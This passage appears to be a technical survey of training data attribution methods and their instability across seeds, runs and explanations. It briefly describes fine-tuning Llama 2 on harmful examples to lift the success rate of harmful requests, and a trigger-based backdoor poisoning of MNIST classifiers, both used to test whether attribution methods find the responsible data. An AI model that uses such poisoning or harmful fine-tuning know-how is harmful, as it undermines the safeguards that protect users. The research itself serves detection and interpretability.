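Representation similarity can still find the right training examples when a distinctive group of them caused the behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples. This raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24 per cent to about 90 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left it at 0.48 per cent, so the harmful group clearly caused the change. For a request about insider trading, similarity of final-layer states ranked instructions for identity theft first, while one influence function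 ranked a text on recycling paper first. Across all test requests, the top example was harmful 97.7 per cent of the time with representation similarity and at most 7.3 per cent with the influence functions and gradient similarity. The test did not measure which of the 20 harmful examples mattered most.

The same similarity method did badly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, where Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts and then asked about those facts in unfamiliar wording. The method is apparently better at finding examples of the same general kind than at finding the source of one fact.

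Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three gradient-based methods against a causal check. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. The methods' top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but not all of them contained the construction or fact, and the proportion that did varied by method.

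### What a comparison between models must hold fixed

A comparison of two models has to use the same attribution method on both, and its scores have to depend on the model. BM25 or an external embedding model would give any two models identical scores for the same texts, so their influence correlation would be 1 however differently they had learned. A system like Steerling's could also make two models look more alike than they are if both models convert their representations into a shared embedding space.

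Naming the method is not enough, because its settings can change the ranking completely. Yu and colleagues kept the model and the documents fixed and changed only the loss used to compute the gradients. One document that stated the fact moved from rank 582 of 1,000 to first. They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The two gradients are related by

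$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

so cross-entropy almost ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently, including the ones that state the fact. In one setting, changing the loss and averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents that the gradient dot product found from 1 to 100 per cent. On a separate fact-tracing benchmark, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. With the new loss, the largest drop in accuracy for TRAK rose from 8 to 40 per cent, so the change also found documents with a larger effect on training.

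The equation also matters when comparing models, because cross-entropy gives the same token less weight in the more confident model. Computing the correlation with both losses would help show whether two models disagree because of their confidence or because they relate the documents differently.

The training documents, test inputs and answers being explained should also be the same for both models. In the study of harmful advice they were not, because each model's scores were computed for its own answers. The sign convention, normalisation, set of parameters and Hessian approximation also need to match, and the damping constant should suit the scale of each model's gradients.

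Repeating the comparison on the same models and documents with a second attribution method can show how much the result depends on the method. For example, two models' scores might have a correlation of 0.2 under influence functions and 0.8 under gradient cosine. Retraining could then show which correlation is closer to the truth.

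## Influence averaged over training runs and followed through training

Most of the scores compared so far describe one finished model. Some researchers instead regard influence as a property of the training procedure, which can produce many different models from the same data. They treat each run as one sample and estimate the average influence over runs, or its distribution. Two runs can therefore rank training examples differently without contradicting each other.

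### Expected influence

Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that how much a training step on an example changes the test loss depends on the network's weights at that step. They therefore define influence relative to the weights and average it over the states that training might produce. The checkpoint version of TracIn already does part of this averaging, since it uses several states from one run.

To estimate this "expected influence", they train many networks with different initial weights and data orders, score the training images with each network, and average the scores. They tested its stability by training two separate sets of 20 networks and correlating the two sets of averages. These are the Pearson correlations, next to those for pairs of single networks:

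| Method | MNIST, single networks | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, single networks | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| TracIn, ideal | 0.411 | 0.667 | 0.241 | 0.820 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
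| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.943 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

Averaging made most methods much more stable, but it did nothing for influence functions. A standard formula shows how much improvement to expect. If each run's scores consist of a shared part plus independent noise of constant size, and two single runs have a correlation of $r$, then two averages of $k$ runs have a correlation of

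$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For representer points on MNIST, this predicts a correlation of 0.994, almost exactly the measured value. For influence functions, it predicts only 0.14 with 20 networks per set, and reaching 0.9 would take about 1,100 per set. The measured correlation is even lower, possibly because a few networks with nearly singular Hessians produce enormous scores that dominate the average. If so, rescaling each network's scores before averaging would help.

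Karthikeyan and Søgaard also tested whether expected influence finds poisoned data. They added a small trigger pattern to 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that the networks learned to read any 0 with the trigger as a 1. The poisoned images should then be the most influential for test images with the trigger. On MNIST, the expected scores from every method they tested gave the poisoned images more influence on average than the clean ones. On CoMNIST, only gradient cosine and the two versions of TracIn did.

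So a score can be stable without being informative. On CoMNIST, averaged representer scores had a correlation of 0.943 between sets of networks but failed to identify the poison. Conversely, influence functions found the poisoned group on MNIST, although their averaged rankings of single images were unrelated between sets of networks in the stability test. That test used clean data, so the comparison is indirect, but a group of 100 images can have a clear average effect even when its members can't be ranked reliably.

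In retraining tests, researchers now commonly average both the scores and the retrained models' outcomes, as Vary and colleagues describe. This still takes too much computation for some studies, so Sindlinger and colleagues trained and attributed with a single seed, which they list as a limitation.

### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* goes beyond the average and sets out to predict the whole distribution of outcomes. Let $P_D$ be the distribution, over training runs on dataset $D$, of some measurement such as the loss on a test example. The distributional influence of training example $z$ is

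$$\operatorname{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the change in the mean, which gives expected influence, or the change in the variance. It could also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other.

An invented case with four equally likely seeds shows why the choice matters. The table gives the test loss after training on all the data, without example A, and without example B:

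| Seed | All data | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Removing training example A raises the loss by 0.1 in every run, so its mean influence is 0.1. Removing training example B lowers the loss by 0.3 in half the runs and raises it by 0.3 in the other half, so its mean influence is zero. B therefore ranks below A by mean influence but above it by Wasserstein distance, which is 0.3 for B and 0.1 for A.

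Example B would also lower the influence correlation between seeds, since it is harmful under seed 1 and helpful under seed 3. Both scores are correct, but averaging would remove the disagreement by giving B a score of zero, even though B matters more than A in every run.

The separate scores contain enough information to predict the change in spread. If $\ell$ is the original loss in a run and $s$ is the change after removal, then

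$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell+s)=\operatorname{Var}(\ell)+2\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,s)+\operatorname{Var}(s).$$

For B this gives $0.01+0.06+0.09=0.16$, as in the table. An analyst who keeps only the average of $s$ can't calculate it.

### Influence functions without convexity

Retraining many times for every example would take too much compute, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* starts from a set of models trained on the full data and estimates how much each would have changed without the example. Applying these changes to the models gives an approximate sample from the distribution of models trained without the example.

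Unrolled differentiation can estimate the shift. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to the amount of weight taken away from example $z$. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, ignoring the random choice of batches, the derivative follows

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the effect of the current one. Once the parameters settle at $\hat\theta$, the derivative stops changing when $Hr=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. If $H$ is invertible, this means

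$$r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

which is the parameter shift in the influence function.

The undamped formula therefore describes the limit of long training. Training approaches this limit most slowly along low-curvature directions, so damping can approximate a shorter run.

The derivation doesn't need the loss to have a single minimum. Each run can end at a different local minimum, and the influence function computed there describes how that run would shift. The full theorem also requires that the learning rate shrink at a suitable pace, that the parameters approach a local minimum quickly enough, and that the example's gradient have no component along directions in which the loss is flat. The limit then contains the inverse of the Hessian only along the curved directions, plus a term along the flat directions that depends on the path training took.

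In a test on a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The missing term mattered little in this test because the network's outputs hardly depended on the flat directions. The theorem better justifies using influence functions in deep learning, but it gives no reason to expect runs that end at different minima to agree.

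### Changing the spread without changing the mean

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* includes a real example much like B. In a one-dimensional regression task, removing one training point changed the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other did. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. The paper also uses influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal should reduce the variance between runs with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

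They also made 20 datasets, each missing a random tenth of the examples, and trained 50 networks on each. They ranked the 20 removals by the size of the shift in the mean and again by the change in variance. On the concrete data, the distances the removals moved between the two rankings added up to 130 places on average, close to the roughly 133 expected from two unrelated rankings of 20 items. On MNIST the total was 106. The removals that most change the mean are therefore mostly not the ones that most change the variance, although noise in variances estimated from 50 runs could account for some of the difference.

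Influence functions may not reliably predict changes in variance. Across these settings, only exact unrolled differentiation predicted them well, despite the success with selected MNIST images.

For changes in the mean, the distributional view helps explain why leave-one-out tests so often fail. With single runs on the concrete data, the predicted effects of removing one example had almost no correlation with the actual effects. The correlation rose as the researchers averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with several hundred. The seeds for the original and retrained networks were chosen independently, so the improvement did not depend on matching the runs. At least in this setting, the estimator was predicting a real effect that was too small to see in one run.

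### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* also replaces a single set of parameters with a distribution, but in its practical form the distribution surrounds one trained model. It begins with a probability distribution over parameters that favours low training loss,

$$p_\beta(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i\beta_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the example's weight, normally 1. (A prior over parameters can multiply the right-hand side without changing the argument.) Influence is the effect of a small change in $\beta_i$ on the expected test loss. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$, and differentiating the normalising constant adds a second term:

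$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\ell_{\text{test}}]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathbb E[\ell_i\,\ell_{\text{test}}]+\mathbb E[\ell_i]\,\mathbb E[\ell_{\text{test}}]=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_{\text{test}}).$$

With the sign convention used here, the influence score is the covariance between the loss on the training example and the loss on the test example. A training example is helpful if parameter settings that fit it better also tend to fit the test example better.

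Sampling from the entire distribution is generally infeasible for a deep network, so the local version adds a penalty $\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ inside the exponent to keep the samples near the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. A sampler takes noisy gradient steps around $\hat\theta$, records the losses on training and test examples, and computes their covariance.

The spread of these samples replaces the inverse Hessian. Near a minimum where the summed training loss has curvature $c$ in some direction, the samples have a variance of about $1/(c+\gamma)$ in that direction. With $\gamma=1$, this is about 0.01 for a curvature of 100 and 0.5 for a curvature of 1, so movement along the flatter direction contributes about 50 times as much to the covariance. A damped influence function with damping $\gamma$ weights the two directions in the same ratio, and the two methods agree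 to first order.

The influence function and the covariance of the losses can differ when gradients vanish. Suppose the losses on a training example and a test example are both $\frac12\theta^2$, and the model is at $\theta=0$. Both gradients are zero, so the influence function gives zero. But the two losses rise together when the parameter moves away from zero, so their covariance is positive.

The main test used an image classifier with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers repeated the experiment with five seeds and measured how well each method predicted the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. The Bayesian method was as accurate as EK-FAC, the approximate influence function used in the study of harmful advice, within the margin of error. It did slightly better than EK-FAC on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones. Both methods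 beat TRAK and gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this classifier, but the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models tested. Retraining those models would have taken too much compute, so the researchers compared only speed on them.

The sampler's settings, such as $\gamma$, help define what the score measures, and the paper gives no rigorous rule for choosing them. Sampling around one model is also different from averaging over training runs. Two runs that end in different valleys have different neighbourhoods, so their Bayesian scores can disagree for the same reason as their damped influence functions. Only the full distribution, which covers every valley, would give both runs the same score.

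### Influence that changes during training

The local Bayesian score can describe any checkpoint because it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. Lee, Smith and colleagues used it to follow influence through training in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). They start from the idea that networks learn in stages, moving between qualitatively different solutions.

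Suppose that, during a transition, the distribution over parameters has probability $\pi$ on the old solution and $1-\pi$ on the new one. The covariance of the two losses then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_{\text{test}})=\text{average covariance within each solution}+\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_{\text{test}}$ are the differences in expected loss between the old solution and the new one. The second part is largest when $\pi$ is one half, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition.

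The averaged influence can also change sign during the transition. Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.03, and that moving to the new solution lowers the loss on the training example by 0.8 but raises the test loss by 0.4. When half the runs have moved, the difference between the solutions contributes $0.25\times0.8\times(-0.4)=-0.08$. The total is then −0.05, so the example is harmful at that point, although it is helpful before and after the transition.

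Lee, Smith and colleagues tested these predictions on a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then finer categories. While the network was learning the first distinction, the training example for a dog helped it learn about a sparrow, but once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered that learning. Influence peaked when the network's representations of two groups split apart.

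The Bayesian scores, retraining without the dog, and an exact calculation for this network all showed a similar pattern over time. The researchers also removed examples only during short windows of training. Removal had the largest effect in the window where the example's Bayesian influence peaked.

They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. Very early in training, learning to predict opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens that continued a pattern from earlier in the text grew from about step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. This timing fits other researchers' findings about when Pythia learns to copy such patterns.

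The Pythia results are averages over classes of tokens and rely only on the Bayesian estimate. The researchers found some causal evidence in a small language model they trained from scratch. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the copying mechanism began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

If influence changes this much within a run, two runs at different stages could disagree for the same reason. This is an inference, since these experiments did not compare runs at different stages. One network might already be separating mammals from birds while another is still separating animals from plants, so training on the dog would hurt predictions on the sparrow in the first network and help them in the second. Two finished models could have the same average loss even though each has progressed further on different skills. To test this, researchers could match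 checkpoints from two runs first by training step and then by the skills they have acquired. If differences in stage cause much of the disagreement, the influence correlation should be higher when checkpoints are matched by skill than by training step.

Scores that add up influence over training, such as TracIn, could also be sensitive to small differences between runs. Lee, Smith and colleagues point out that helpful and harmful contributions from different stages might cancel. If one run has contributions of +5.1 and −5.0, and another has +5.0 and −5.1, the totals are +0.1 and −0.1, so the final scores have opposite signs even though the contributions are almost identical.

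### A model, a run or a procedure?

The main objection to averaging over runs is that it doesn't explain the one model that somebody is using. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put this in terms of prediction error. If $f$ is the outcome of retraining on a changed dataset and $\hat f$ is the prediction, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

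A better attribution method can shrink only the first term. The second term comes from random choices in training, so even a perfect method of this kind would predict the average new model rather than a particular one.

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, which makes the second term zero. Their method, MAGIC, then differentiates exactly through every training step to estimate how this specific run would have ended with different data. When they removed random sets of 1 per cent of the training data, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses of a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Each test example requires three to five times as much computation as training the model once.

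Averaging the scores for individual runs can also answer the question about the procedure, but the individual scores can't be recovered from the average. In the invented example above, B could have either helped or harmed the model from seed 3 and still have a mean influence of zero.

However, fixing the finished model does not determine which model training would have produced without a given example. Nguyen and colleagues note that retraining on the smaller dataset could still produce many different models. MAGIC selects one of them by reusing the original run's random choices. This definition is clear, but someone who deletes the example and retrains with different random choices may get a different result.

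Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider people who have only the finished model, such as those who download it. They measure how sensitive that model is to a training example, instead of what the example contributed during training. To do this, they continue training the model with and without the example, take the difference between the results, and average it over random data orders. So even a question about one fixed model can require an average, but over possible further training instead of past runs. In their experiments, gradient similarity sometimes approximated this measure well at first but got worse as the further training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best.

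Wei and colleagues thus distinguish between attribution that describes a training algorithm, one path through training, and a final model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) similarly recommends deciding what to estimate before choosing how to estimate it. Scores for two paths can both be accurate yet almost uncorrelated.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and synthetic arithmetic and used MAGIC to score the influence of 512-token blocks. Over an entire run, the scores barely predicted the results of retraining. Over 100-step windows in the larger model, they predicted them well, with linear datamodelling scores between 0.86 and 0.99. But scores for the same blocks barely correlated between runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser, with rank correlations of −0.01 to 0.09.

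Where the scores passed the retraining test, estimation error is unlikely to explain the disagreement, which seems to come from the runs themselves. Scores from runs with small batches did not always pass. The test also stays within one run, so it counts any effect that depends on that run's exact path. It can't show whether the finished models depend on different blocks in a lasting way.

The runs agreed on which kinds of data had strong effects, but not on which blocks helped. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their usual share of both the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks and the most harmful 5 per cent. The average score for each kind was close to zero, yet removing a whole kind could have a large effect. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight passes through the data, the model solved none of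 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of blocks at random. The worked examples shared the format of the test, so some of their effect may have come from teaching the format instead of the arithmetic.

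## Studies of other explanations: input features and internal mechanisms

Researchers explain predictions by scoring the influence of training examples, by pointing to parts of the input, such as pixels or genes, or by identifying a mechanism inside the network. The last two kinds of explanation also often differ between equally good models, so differences in influence are part of a wider pattern. But they are not simply a special case of differences in feature explanations, because either can occur without the other.

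### Same prediction, different input features

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on five classification tasks. Three tasks used tables of numbers, such as 617 acoustic measurements of a spoken letter, and small fully connected networks. The other two used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with a larger image network. They varied only the initial weights in one pool, only the data order in another, and only dropout, which switches off random units during training, in a third. In a fourth pool they varied all three.

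They measured three things in each pool:

- The size of the Rashomon set, for tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of test accuracy.
- Ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which any networks in the set disagreed.
- Attribution overlap, the share of top-ranked input features that two networks had in common when both predicted the same class for an input. They ranked the features with four methods, including input gradients and occlusion, which blanks out part of the input.

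On the tabular data, the source of randomness mattered a good deal:

| What varied | Size of Rashomon set | Ambiguity | Attribution overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Usually smallest | Highest | Generally lowest |
| Data order | Usually largest | Lower | Generally higher |
| Dropout | Usually second largest | Lower | Generally higher |

Varying the initial weights produced the smallest sets of networks but the most disagreement, which is striking because adding networks to a set cannot lower its ambiguity. Varying everything at once gave much the same results as varying the initial weights alone. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that influence was noisier when the initial weights varied than when only the batches did.

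The three sources differed less on images. Ambiguity reached about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 but mostly stayed below 20 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, and attribution overlap hardly changed with the tolerance. Apicella and colleagues suggest that two attribution maps are more likely to agree by accident on images, where the top 10 per cent contains hundreds of values. But chance alone would produce an average overlap of 10 per cent regardless of the number of features, so accidental agreement can't explain a higher average. The image tasks also used a different architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

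They conclude that models that make the same predictions can still have different explanations. They count two networks as agreeing on an input if both pick the same class. This is a fairly weak condition, since the networks may give that class very different probabilities.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) had already compared networks with more closely matched outputs in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varying only the initial weights, and kept those within 5 per cent of the best accuracy. The average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities was between 0.002 and 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature explanations still varied widely under most combinations of attribution method and metric.

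How much they varied depended on the metric. Suppose two networks give four features the scores (0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30). Their top two features are completely different, but the Euclidean distance between the lists is only about 0.04. With scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0), the top two features are the same, but the distance is 0.7. Müller and colleagues found that overlap and distance usually gave very different results, and that which one showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the attribution method. The two measures have different scales, so a higher average on one is not in itself a contradiction. It would be more worrying if the pairs of networks that were most alike on one measure were not the most alike on the other.

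Some attribution methods use random samples, so running them twice on the same network and input can give different explanations. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others before their explanations stabilized. Müller and colleagues therefore fixed a high number of samples before comparing networks.

### Why features and influence can disagree separately

Two networks that give the same output for every input must have the same input gradients and occlusion scores, because both depend only on the function from input to output. Influence also depends on how that function would change if the parameters changed. In the worked example from the theory section, both models output $u$ for every input, so their feature explanations would be identical, but their undamped influence scores have a correlation of only 0.10.

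The opposite can also happen. Take two models with one parameter each,

$$f_A(x)=a\,x_1,\qquad f_B(x)=b\,x_2,$$

and data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Training gives $a=b$, so the predictions match on all the data. Every feature-attribution method that looks at the function credits $x_1$ in model $A$ and $x_2$ in model $B$. But each training example has the same loss gradient in both models, and the Hessians are equal too, so the influence correlation is exactly 1.

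A study of feature attributions therefore can't establish how much influence scores will disagree, even for the same networks. The second example also suggests how Müller and colleagues could find such different explanations among networks with nearly equal outputs. They compared outputs only on held-out data, but input gradients and occlusion also depend on how a network responds to inputs unlike those data.

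### Equally accurate models that select different genes

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) presents EvoXplain, which trains a model many times, computes a feature explanation for each version and checks whether the explanations form clusters. The main experiment used 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The patients were split into training and test sets in 100 ways, and each split was used with 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Average accuracy was 98.4 per cent and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly regularised models.

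The strongly and weakly regularised models relied on noticeably different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for the strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits and for the weakly regularised models in none. The counts for CCK were 2 and 87.

The number of clusters depended on the attribution method. With LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, the algorithm found two clusters in every split. With SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features, it found between two and six. The explanations changed gradually as regularisation weakened, so the clusters are sections of a continuous path. A logistic regression with this penalty has a single optimum for each dataset and regularisation strength, so the differences within a split come from the strength the analyst chooses and not from randomness in training.

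Averaging explanations did not solve the problem. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who each averaged explanations over ten splits and a range of strengths, then reported the top 50 genes. Each list typically shared 41 genes with that of the closest single model. Where the analyst centred the range mostly determined which model was closest, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in a larger simulation. None of the 50 lists included HMGCS2. For 43 analysts, the list combined genes from both ends of the path more fully than any model they had averaged. Expected influence is also an average, so it carries the same risk.

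When only the seed changed, boosted trees gave nearly identical explanations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 under SHAP. For neural networks the average was 0.86, and in many splits a few networks out of 100 had almost reversed explanations. Those reversals might be an artefact, because adding the same function to the scores of both classes leaves every predicted probability unchanged but can change the SHAP values for one class's score. Similarly, rescaling a ReLU unit can change gradient similarity without changing the network's predictions.

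Bensmail also reconstructed a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. Two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. To test whether this came from the models or from the patients being explained, Bensmail compared gene lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of shared genes divided by the number in either list. The overlap was 0.89 for one model explained on two separate groups of patients and 0.11 for two models explained on the same patients, so the differences clearly came from the models. However, the models had trained on different patients, and their scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, so the result doesn't cleanly show how much equally good models of the same data differ.

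Interchangeable genes may be part of the reason. When Bensmail replaced the genes in the tumour task with a smaller set of uncorrelated combinations, the separate clusters disappeared. The replacement also discarded information, so the result is only suggestive. Near-duplicate training examples could make influence scores unstable in the same way.

### One model with many valid mechanisms

In all of these experiments, the explanations varied because there were many models. A single model can also have many explanations. For example, attribution methods are known to disagree about the same model, often because they answer different questions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a language-model feature's association with an answer generally does not determine the effect of changing that feature. When they removed single features,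 gradient-based predictions got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while predictions from association did so in only 17 to 35 per cent.

Incompatible explanations are more troubling when many of them answer the same question and pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to recover the algorithm a network has learned. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

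Their first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A mechanistic explanation has to specify both the algorithm and the units that carry it out.

One research strategy is to first find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when run on its own, and then work out what each unit in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then assigned a logic gate to each unit, requiring the gate's values to be consistent with the unit's activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

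The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units in the network that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to assign these values to units that passed the test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

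No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second.

These counts probably exaggerate how different the explanations are, since two circuits may differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four input combinations, so reproducing its answers is an easy test. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. More complicated behaviour may therefore rule out more candidates. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

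A search procedure can reliably return the same explanation even when other valid explanations exist. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method whose circuits overlapped by 97 per cent on average when the search ran again with different random choices, but such a method could pick the same one of 85 valid circuits every time.

The tools for finding features in larger models have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that when the autoencoder was trained again with another seed, 92 per cent of the features reappeared with a dictionary of 512 features, but only 55 per cent with one of 32,768.

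### Does the variety undermine the explanations?

Some researchers think it does, at least when people use a model to learn about the world. Müller and colleagues argue that there are too many workable solutions for anyone to expect to find them all, which makes neural networks poor tools for forming hypotheses about how the data arose. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on disease data. A circuit in that model should not count as an explanation of the disease unless it reappears when the model is retrained from different initial weights.

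The other view is that each explanation is true of its own model, and that the range of explanations is worth knowing. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Deng and Barnard search for a small group of good models with diverse feature attributions. They find a range of explanations similar to or wider than that from exhaustive methods, using up to about 100 times fewer models. ModelDiff similarly treats disagreement about training examples as informative.

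These views are compatible when there are many models and each has one explanation. Someone who wants to know which genes matter in cancer should worry that a model's use of HMGCS2 depends on the strength of a penalty. But someone auditing a particular classifier only needs to know whether that classifier uses the gene.

The second view works less well for the XOR network, because the incompatible explanations all concern the same model and can't be reconciled by assigning each to a different model. Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it, rather than require a unique one. Physicists already accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. The other response is to set stricter standards, for example by requiring an explanation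 to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation.

### How training examples differ from features and circuits

Disagreement about influence between two seeds is mostly of the first kind, with many models and one set of scores for each. Once an analyst has fixed the model, the formula, the damping and the other settings, every training example has exactly one score, so there is no equivalent of 45,543 explanations that all pass. The analyst still has to decide what to estimate, but a fully specified retraining procedure, with every random choice fixed as in MAGIC, has one correct answer, and retraining can show that a set of scores is wrong. The tests that Méloux and colleagues applied gave no way to choose between the surviving circuits.

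Comparing influence is also simpler than comparing mechanisms, because two models share their training examples but not their internal units. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that small transformers trained with different seeds had the same features after a rotation aligned their activations, so some of the apparent differences in mechanism are only differences in coordinates. A rotation can't explain a low influence correlation, because rotating the last layer's features doesn't change the scores computed from that layer.

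Models that differ in detail do seem to agree at a coarser level. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that autoencoder features that rarely match across seeds tend to lie in small subspaces that do recur. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models with different seeds and found very similar large-scale structure. Similarly, models can agree on the effects of whole datasets while disagreeing about single examples.

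More training data may improve agreement between models' feature explanations more than agreement between their influence rankings. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, compared SHAP explanations from well-performing models of several types on five tabular datasets. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training samples and gradually converged as the number of samples grew. The number of features stayed the same, so each extra sample added evidence about the same small set of features. With influence, each extra sample is also another item to rank. A larger dataset tends to shrink the effect of any one example and to contain more near-duplicates of it, so the ranking of single examples could stay unstable even as the models' feature explanations converge.

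## How to interpret a correlation between two models' influence scores

A rank correlation of 0.3 between two models' influence scores might mean that the models depend on different data. It might also mean that the scores are noisy, or that the models agree on a few important examples and on little else. The following steps help to separate these cases:

1. Compute the correlation separately for each test example, and look at the spread as well as the average.
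2. Choose a measure of agreement that suits the purpose.
3. Check how much of the agreement comes from labels, answer formats and gradient size.
4. Compute the seed baseline of each model in exactly the same way.
5. Correct for noise, if the baselines are high enough.
6. Retrain to choose between the explanations that remain.

### One test example at a time

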